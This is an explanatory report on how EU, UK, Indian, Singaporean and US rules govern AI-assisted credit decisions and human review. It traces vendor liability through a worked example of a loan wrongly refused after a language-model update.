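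Several points favour treating the AI's recommendation as the decision. The AI evaluates the baker's finances automatically, and a refusal affects her significantly. The ruling also means that a decision can be made before the final signature. If the officers at this bank follow 98 of every 100 AI recommendations to refuse, that looks a lot like "almost all cases".

But agreement alone doesn't prove that the officers relied on the AI, since both may be right about the same weak borrowers. The bank could test this by giving officers 100 of these files without the recommendation. If they refuse 96, the recommendation seldom changes the result. If they refuse 70, the recommendation probably accounts for more than a quarter of the refusals, and the bank would struggle to argue that its officers decide independently.

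There are also reasons to distinguish the memo from the score in SCHUFA, which was a probability that one company calculated and sent to another. The baker's bank runs its own system and holds her file, so she doesn't face the same problem of a lender that can't explain the result and an agency that doesn't have to. A memo also gives an officer more facts to question than a single number does.

For a memo prepared inside the bank, whether Article 22 applies therefore depends more directly on whether the officer was really involved in the decision. If the officer's involvement was a formality, the decision was solely automated and Article 22 applies even without the SCHUFA judgment. That judgment matters more when an outside company supplies a rating or recommendation that the bank nearly always follows. It matters least for financial spreading, because a tool that only copies figures from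 the baker's tax return into a template hasn't evaluated her.

If Article 22 applies, the bank can still use the AI system, but it needs one of the three exceptions and must offer the matching safeguards.

### What the lender has to explain

A second judgment concerns an Austrian mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment rated her credit standing as insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision.

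The company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Most borrowers couldn't use a formula anyway. The court suggested that showing how much different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. For example, a lender might tell the baker that it counted €2,100 of monthly income and would have approved the loan at €2,400. If she earns €2,500, she knows that there is an error in the file.

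A company can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. According to an article on Mondaq, it has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the borrower's. The article predicts further disputes about when and how this should happen.

These explanations are harder to give when a language model recommended the refusal. A lender can rerun a scoring model with a higher income to see what changes. It can also query a language model again, but the reasons the model gives may not match what influenced its recommendation.

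### Credit under the AI Act

The AI Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. That entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so it doesn't cover a tool that only looks for forged bank statements.

High-risk systems are allowed, but Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment didn't make people more cautious.

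The lender that uses the system, called the deployer, has its own duties. It has to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- follow the provider's instructions and make sure that the data it enters is relevant;
- monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them;
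- assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it for credit.

A bank that builds its own system has both sets of duties, but neither set requires a person to approve each loan. A bank could let software decide small loans while trained staff monitor the results and step in when something looks wrong, if the bank also complies with the GDPR.

### The dates after the 2026 changes

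The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and now in force, changed the timetable. Its preamble attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The new date for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties on credit is 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI built into regulated products such as machinery, not to lending. A lender in December 2026 therefore doesn't yet have to meet the Act's oversight and deployer duties, though Article 22 of the GDPR already binds it. Systems in use before the new date will generally be exempt from the high-risk duties until someone significantly changes their design.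 A stable scoring model could stay exempt for years, but a language model that its supplier keeps replacing is less likely to.

The delay covers only the parts of the Act that the amendments specifically moved, as the law firm Steptoe notes. Article 86, which lets people ask a deployer to explain the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them, isn't in the delayed sections, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems don't apply until December 2027. A borrower who relied on Article 86 now would probably face an argument about whether it has any effect yet.

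The 2026 regulation also eased a duty that applied to every AI system. Lenders previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, and now have to take measures to support that literacy. The regulation also allows lenders that use AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a European bank could find it hard to discover that its system treats borrowers of different origins differently.

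### Company loans and preparatory work

The GDPR doesn't cover data about a company as such, and the AI Act's high-risk entry on credit covers only individuals. If the manufacturer with the $100,000 insurance gain were a German company, it would have no right to human review under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the AI that assessed it wouldn't be high-risk under that entry.

The company's owner might have such rights, though. Banks often want the owner to guarantee the loan, and then look at the owner's house, savings and debts. An AI system that judges whether the owner could honour the guarantee is evaluating an individual. The baker is also an individual, although her loan is for a business. A bank that uses one system for all its small-business customers may find it simpler to treat the whole system as high-risk than to separate companies from sole traders and guarantors.

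Even for individuals, the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence the decision. These systems may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The Act's preamble mentions software that classifies documents, turns unstructured data into structured data or searches files. Much of the work of preparing a credit file fits these descriptions. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals, that is, automatically evaluates things like their financial situation or reliability.

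The table shows how this would probably work for the baker's loan. These are readings of the text, not rulings.

| What the AI does | Likely treatment from December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Sorts uploaded documents by type | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Copies figures from her tax return | Exempt, if it does nothing else |
| Decides which of her income will recur | Doubtful, because it shapes the assessment |
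| Calculates what she can afford and flags a shortfall | Probably high-risk, because it evaluates her finances |
| Recommends refusal or suggests a rating | High-risk |

The third row is the hardest. If the baker received an insurance payment after a fire, a tool that copies it into "other income" turns a document into data, but one that removes it from her income makes a judgement that could turn an approval into a refusal. Sellers may call both "spreading". A provider that relies on the exemption has to document why, so a bank can ask for that document and compare it with what the tool now does.

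The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for a person to intervene whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of their data. The borrower can ask for an explanation and for a review of both the assessment and the decision. This right applies even when the decision wasn't solely automated, so it is much harder for a lender to avoid by adding a person's signature. The directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000 to people borrowing for private purposes, so it wouldn't help the baker with her business loan.

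### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A British lender may now generally automate a credit decision on any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, provided it offers safeguards. Previously, the decision had to fall under one of three exceptions.

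The safeguards apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. This could matter for AI that reads bank statements, because payments to a clinic or a mosque reveal that sort of information.

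The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend or what they must read. A lender judging whether human involvement is meaningful has to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. For the baker's memo, this raises much the same question as SCHUFA. British courts may take account of that judgment but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU made it after Britain left the EU.

Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. The FCA relies on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that make named senior managers accountable for their areas. The Mills Review and the FCA's examples of good and poor practice help lenders interpret these duties but don't create a general requirement for a person to approve loans. Most lending to companies falls outside the FCA's consumer credit rules.

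The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, has principles for managing models that apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The April 2026 US guidance leaves out generative AI, but the British principles could cover a language model that drafts memos on company borrowers, because they define models to include systems with qualitative outputs. A large British bank may therefore have to test the system that assessed the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer has no right to a human review.

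### India

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) published its final guidance on models on 3 December 2026, after a committee on responsible AI in finance reported in August 2025 and a draft followed in June 2026. The guidance applies to AI that generates content or can act on its own, and the RBI expects human oversight and checks on outputs, according to Kumari (2026) in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*.

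The RBI document has limited legal force. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that the RBI describes it as guidance and sets no date for putting it into practice. Lenders can adapt the principles to their size and risks, but the RBI still expects them to have ways to override or shut down AI models, to review outputs regularly, and to prevent employees from relying on them blindly. The RBI declined to set a uniform standard for human oversight, so two lenders could give their reviewers very different amounts of time and information.

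The RBI's June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), was more specific in places. Overseers were to have enough expertise to challenge and override outputs, and lenders were to consider "decision fatigue" as well as automation bias. When rating an AI model's risk, a lender was also to consider how heavily it relied on the model and how much autonomy it gave the model. That would cover a memo-writing tool whose recommendations officers nearly always accept, even if the tool has no formal power to approve anything.

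Reports differ on which committee must approve high-risk models, though in neither account does the committee approve the loans. Kumari describes a senior management committee, while EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) names the board's risk management committee. The EconoTimes version matches the June draft, so Kumari's account of the revised text is more likely to be right.

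The final definition of a model excludes fixed rules that don't rely on statistical, financial or similar theories. Part of State Bank of India's "business rule engine" for small firms might therefore not count as a model, but a credit bureau score that feeds the engine would. Mint adds that lenders still need suitable controls for excluded systems that are material to their business.

The guidance has less effect on offshore review than one might expect from India's large share of that work. It applies to institutions that the RBI regulates, including non-bank lenders, credit bureaus and Indian branches of foreign banks. The draft doesn't list outsourcing providers or captive centres among them. When analysts in Bangalore check an AI-written memo for a bank in New York or London, the rules on the credit decision come mainly from the lending bank's regulator.

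An Indian borrower can complain about a model that deals with consumers. The June draft would also have let customers talking to an AI system switch to a person. Neither gives borrowers a right to have a person decide the application again, and India's data protection law has no equivalent of Article 22.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. None of the guidelines has taken effect yet. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls and capabilities apply a year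 later. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

How well a bank follows guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) can affect how MAS rates its risks, though the guidelines aren't law and breaking them isn't an offence. Controls should match the possible harm. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* says a basic policy is enough for AI that proofreads emails or summarises internal meetings, while AI used for credit decisions needs closer scrutiny and stronger controls. It adds that lenders should pay particular attention to bias that could unfairly deny individuals credit.

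Spreading falls between those examples. Summarising a borrower's accounts may use the same technology as summarising a meeting, but a mistake could change the debt service coverage ratio and lead to a bad loan. Since the basic tier is for AI whose failure is unlikely to cause material harm, a bank would struggle to place a spreading tool there unless someone reliably checked its figures. Each bank should also keep an inventory of its AI that records the approved uses and the people accountable, which would help it notice when staff start using a tool bought for spreading to draft recommendations.

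### Must a person decide, review or have real power?

| Rules | Must a person decide? | Can the borrower demand review by a person? | Must that person be able to change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Yes, unless one of three exceptions applies | Individuals, after a solely automated decision based on contract or consent | Yes, under the authorities' guidelines |
| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | No, but people must oversee the system | No, only an explanation | Overseers must have authority and be able to reverse results |
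| Britain | Generally no | Individuals, if no person was meaningfully involved | Implied by the right to contest, but not spelled out |
| India | No | Borrowers can complain, but have no right to a new decision | Lenders should be able to override the AI |
| Singapore | No | Not under the guidelines | Lenders should have human oversight suited to the risk |

Under the GDPR and the British rules, the baker can ask for a person to intervene if software refuses her and nobody reads the file. She has no such right if a loan officer reads the memo and makes a real but hurried decision, even if the officer missed the same error. A lender can therefore reduce its duties by involving a person before the decision, when that person has less reason to doubt the file than someone who has just heard the baker's objection.

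The GDPR guidelines expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, including anything the borrower adds. Of all these rules, they deal most directly with reviewers who can change a result but lack the information to judge it.

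## Who is responsible when a vendor's AI does the review?

The lender is responsible for the credit file and the decision, whoever prepared them. US and European regulators held banks to this rule when offshore analysts did the work, and the same rule applies when a supplier's AI does it. But a bank may struggle to get enough information from an AI supplier to check the work, and the bank usually bears most of the cost of the supplier's mistakes.

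### Controls designed for offshore staff

The main US text is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued in 2023. When a bank outsources work, the agencies expect it to meet the same legal and safety standards as if its own employees did the work. The guidance also covers services from a bank's affiliates and subsidiaries, so it applies to captive centres.

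A bank that sends financial spreading to Bangalore would first do due diligence on the provider, examining its finances, experience and controls. It would also ask whether the provider runs background checks on staff who can see borrowers' data. The contract would then set service levels, such as returning 98 percent of spreads within 24 hours with errors in no more than 1 percent of fields. The agencies warn against targets that reward volume or speed without regard for accuracy. The contract would normally let the bank audit the provider and its main subcontractors, and the bank could have its own analysts redo a sample of spreads each month.

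The guidance advises banks that use foreign providers to consider privacy laws, rules on sending information across borders, and where subcontractors are located. It doesn't specify where data must stay.

These controls suit work that changes slowly. If one of 15 analysts leaves, the bank can ask who the replacement is, and the other 14 carry on as before.

### What changes when the supplier provides AI

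When a supplier changes the model behind its product, the effect is like replacing all 15 analysts overnight. Suppose the supplier spreads 800 sets of accounts a month, and an update early in the month introduces an error into 5 percent of them. If the bank checks 40 spreads at the end of the month, it has an 87 percent chance of picking at least one faulty one, but by then nearly 40 faulty spreads may have reached an approver. If the supplier had announced the update, the bank could have tested the new version on old files first.

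The vendor may not control the update either. Many software vendors build their products on another company's language model, which that company can change or withdraw. A bank that has carefully examined the vendor may know very little about the company whose model reads its borrowers' accounts.

A bank can also acquire AI through a product it already uses. National Law Review warns that existing vendors may add AI functions, change the underlying model or connect agents to a bank's systems while the contract stays the same. An outsourcing provider can similarly give its analysts an AI tool. If spreads still arrive on time and pass the monthly sample check, the provider has met its service levels and may see no reason to tell the bank about the change.

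Old contracts often don't clearly cover a provider's switch from analysts to AI. The agencies suggest that a contract require notice of new subcontractors, changes in key staff and other initiatives that could affect the work. That switch probably counts as such an initiative. But if the contract mentions only subcontractors and key staff, the bank and the provider could disagree about whether a model developer is a subcontractor. Confidentiality clauses raise a similar problem. They typically let a provider share data where necessary to deliver the service, and the provider may argue that sending accounts to a language model is necessary.

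Pricing is also a weakness, because a bank that pays per analyst may be paying for capacity the provider no longer uses, as Wilson and Cameron point out.

### US rules for vendors

In the vendor section of SR 26-2, the April 2026 guidance on models, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret. They still consider it good practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data, have someone validate it, and monitor its results. If the vendor adapts the model for the bank, the bank should document and justify the changes.

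This section covers a vendor's credit scoring model but not a language model that spreads accounts, because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. A bank can still use the same method on a language model by testing it on old files with known answers, which doesn't require the vendor's code. The test would show how often the tool failed on those files but not why, so the bank would struggle to predict which new borrowers' accounts the tool will misread.

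The OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners deals with generative AI directly. National Law Review picks out four vendor issues in it: whether the bank can see what vendor-run agents are doing, whether the vendor reports AI incidents, how the parties handle changes in what the AI does, and who is responsible under the contract for model errors or harm to customers. The article suggests adding AI terms to existing contracts, including limits on training models with customer data and rules for the other AI companies a vendor relies on.

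The law firm Mayer Brown recommends that the contract state what a provider may do with AI agents and exactly when an agent must stop and ask a person. For spreading financial statements, the bank might let an agent copy figures and request missing documents, but require a person's approval before it changes an adjustment to cash flow. The firm also advises banks to list each agent a provider uses as a separate use case. These are suggestions, not OCC requirements, but the bank can test whether a provider complies with clauses like these.

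In September 2026 the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed to replace the 2023 general guidance on vendors, and they are taking comments until 16 December, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in effect until they adopt a final version.

Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what their providers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. Examiners would defer more to a bank's reasonable judgement of the risk. They could not criticise a bank merely because a contract lacks a term they consider good practice, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*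 (2026). Banks would oversee subcontractors mainly through the vendor that hired them. They could also treat some arrangements with their affiliates as lower-risk, which might ease the rules for captive centres.

For AI, this would mean relying on the software vendor to supervise the model developer. That is realistic, since a small bank is unlikely to be able to audit a large AI company, but it works only if the vendor knows enough about the model and shares what it knows. The agencies warn that when a vendor won't provide information the bank reasonably needs, other sources may not be good enough. But they also expect banks to leave some risks unresolved where they lack bargaining power, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A community bank could therefore document that its vendor refuses to give notice of model updates,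 accept the risk and keep using the product.

The FDIC also wants an independent body to help certify whether vendors meet regulators' guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Shared certification would spare hundreds of small banks from asking a vendor the same questions. It would be less useful for checking how a vendor's product handles one bank's definition of cash flow, so the bank would still have to test that itself.

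### Two sets of rules in Europe

The EU has separate rules for banks' use of outside technology and other outside services. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers information and communication technology. For other services, banks follow guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that sets common standards for bank supervision. The EBA published new guidelines on 18 September 2026 to replace its 2019 outsourcing guidelines, but hasn't yet set the date from which they apply, according to Mondaq's *Third-party Risk Management*.

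An offshore team that spreads accounts by hand therefore comes under the EBA's guidelines, and a subscription to AI spreading software comes under DORA. A team that checks the AI's output combines the two. The EBA leaves it to banks to classify such services, and Mondaq warns that a misclassified service could be covered by neither regime. Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) explains that both can also apply at once, and a bank may keep one combined register of its suppliers. For AI-assisted spreading, the safer course is to apply both and record which parts of the service come under each.

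The new guidelines cover more services than the old ones. They apply to any non-ICT service that regularly supports one of the bank's functions, even if the supplier doesn't take over the whole function, so they would cover a provider whose analysts only review doubtful figures. They also apply to services within a banking group, so European captive centres would get less relief than the US proposal might give.

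The guidelines require more contract clauses. Banks must update existing contracts for critical or important functions within two years, but can leave other contracts until they are renewed or amended, according to A&O Shearman's *The EU’s New Regime For Third-Party Providers Of Non-ICT Services*. A bank that doesn't class its spreading as critical or important could therefore spend several more years under an old contract that doesn't mention AI.

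Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* notes that the EBA also kept its requirement that banks not become "empty shells". A bank whose staff can no longer spread accounts would find it hard to judge whether its supplier does so correctly.

### One wrongly refused loan

This example uses the US manufacturer's original application, with no insurance gain and a DSCR of 1.25. Part of the new loan will pay off an old one, so the $960,000 in yearly debt payments correctly excludes the old loan. The bank's outsourcing provider uses a vendor's spreading software, which runs on a developer's language model.

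The developer updates its model. The new version finds the old loan in the accounts and adds its $140,000 of yearly payments to the debt service, although the application says the loan will be repaid. The DSCR falls to 1.09 ($1,200,000 ÷ $1,100,000), below the bank's minimum of 1.20. The software gives the $140,000 a high confidence score because it copied the figure correctly. The provider's analyst checks only flagged figures, so he or she doesn't see it. The loan officer reads the memo and rejects the application.

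Everyone involved has an excuse. The developer sells a general model and never promised that it could spread accounts. The vendor wasn't told about the update. The provider followed the agreed procedure, and the loan officer relied on a memo from a provider the bank had approved. None of these excuses changes the bank's responsibility to the manufacturer, because the bank made the decision.

The bank also has to explain the refusal if the manufacturer asks in writing within the time allowed. It must give its real reasons, in this case that debt payments were too high for the company's cash flow, and can't simply refer the manufacturer to the vendor. The manufacturer would spot the mistake at once if the notice mentioned the old loan, but might miss it if the notice gave only the general reason. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a refused individual in the EU might also be able to demand an explanation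 from an outside company if the lender nearly always follows that company's rating.

To find out what happened, the bank needs records that the four companies hold separately. A likely division is:

| Company | Records it is likely to hold | What they would show |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model versions and dates of changes | That the model changed before the refusal |
| Software vendor | Instructions to the model, extracted figures, source links | Where the $140,000 came from |
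| Outsourcing provider | Flags, corrections and the name of the checker | That nobody reviewed the figure |
| Bank | Application, memo, decision and reasons | That the application explained the repayment |

The bank has a contract only with the provider, so to get the other records it needs that contract to require the provider to obtain them from the vendor, and the vendor from the developer. The 2023 guidance recommends contract terms on keeping and sharing such information, including with regulators. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and the manufacturer complains on day 50, the bank can prove what it decided but not how the wrong figure arose. Running the file again may not show the cause, because a newer version of the model might produce the correct figure.

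### Who pays for the mistake

Software and outsourcing contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees, and exclude lost profits. Suppose the update affected two months of applications, and the bank spends $900,000 rechecking files, settling complaints and paying lawyers. The bank pays the provider $300,000 a year, the provider pays the vendor $100,000, and the vendor pays the developer $40,000. All of these amounts are invented. If every supplier accepts fault and pays up to a cap of one year's fees, the cost is divided like this:

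| Company | Initial cost or payment | Recovers from its supplier | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $900,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Outsourcing provider | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Software vendor | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Model developer | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The bank bears two-thirds of the cost, and the developer, whose update caused the error, bears less than 5 percent. The bank could bear all of it if the provider successfully argues that it did what the contract required. The bank also loses the interest it would have earned on the refused loans.

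The table doesn't include the manufacturer's own losses, such as an order it couldn't fill without the new machine. The manufacturer has no contract with any of the suppliers. It could complain to the bank, but an honest mistake isn't discrimination, and a bank generally has no duty to lend. The manufacturer may well get its loan eventually, but without compensation for the delay.

The agencies advise banks to consider whether a cap is in proportion to the loss they might suffer, and this one plainly isn't. A large bank might negotiate a higher cap, and according to the 2023 guidance, banks can sometimes gain an advantage by negotiating as a group. The proposed guidance would count a credible indemnity (a supplier's promise to cover certain losses) as lowering the risk of using that supplier. That makes sense for the bank's finances but doesn't help a borrower who was wrongly refused.

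Standard insurance policies leave significant gaps for claims involving generative AI, according to American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). It cites a report that found US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, although such lawsuits must have been rare in 2021.

In June 2024, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, proposed dividing responsibility differently. Companies using AI bore most of the responsibility when it was faulty, and Hsu suggested borrowing the shared responsibility model of cloud computing, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). In that model, cloud providers and their customers divide operation, maintenance and security according to the level of service the customer buys. For the manufacturer's loan, the developer might have to announce updates, the vendor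 to retest its product, and the bank to check the result against the application. The bank would still answer to the borrower, but it would have a clearer claim against a supplier that failed to do its part.

### When many lenders depend on the same models

If one bank wrongly refuses a borrower, the borrower can normally try another. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 5 percent of sound borrowers. If their errors are unrelated, all three will refuse one sound borrower in 8,000. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes at all three, they will all refuse one in 20. The real figure would probably fall between the two, because banks have different policies and give the model different instructions.

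When many banks rely on the same AI supplier, one failure can also affect them all at once. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking* recommends that banks and their regulators study what would happen if an important AI supplier changed its model, went offline, was hacked or proved hard to replace. The association represents banks, which would benefit if suppliers took on more of the responsibility, but the risk it describes is real. The 2023 guidance suggests that banks plan how to move work to another provider or bring it in-house. Switching software vendors won't help if both products run on the same model, and a bank that ended its offshore contract years ago may have no trained analysts to call on.

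The EBA noted banks' growing reliance on outside providers when it consulted on its guidelines in 2025. That assessment covers suppliers in general and doesn't measure how many lenders use the same AI model. The final guidelines require both banks and their supervisors to monitor concentration. Supervisors' monitoring matters because a bank can't see who else depends on its suppliers.

US regulators have concentrated on a different group of suppliers, the few companies that run the basic account systems of most community banks. In September 2026 they complained that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Three of the agencies also issued a separate statement on supervising some of these companies' services. The statement is aimed at account systems, so a model developer that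 supplies many lenders' spreading software would probably fall outside it.
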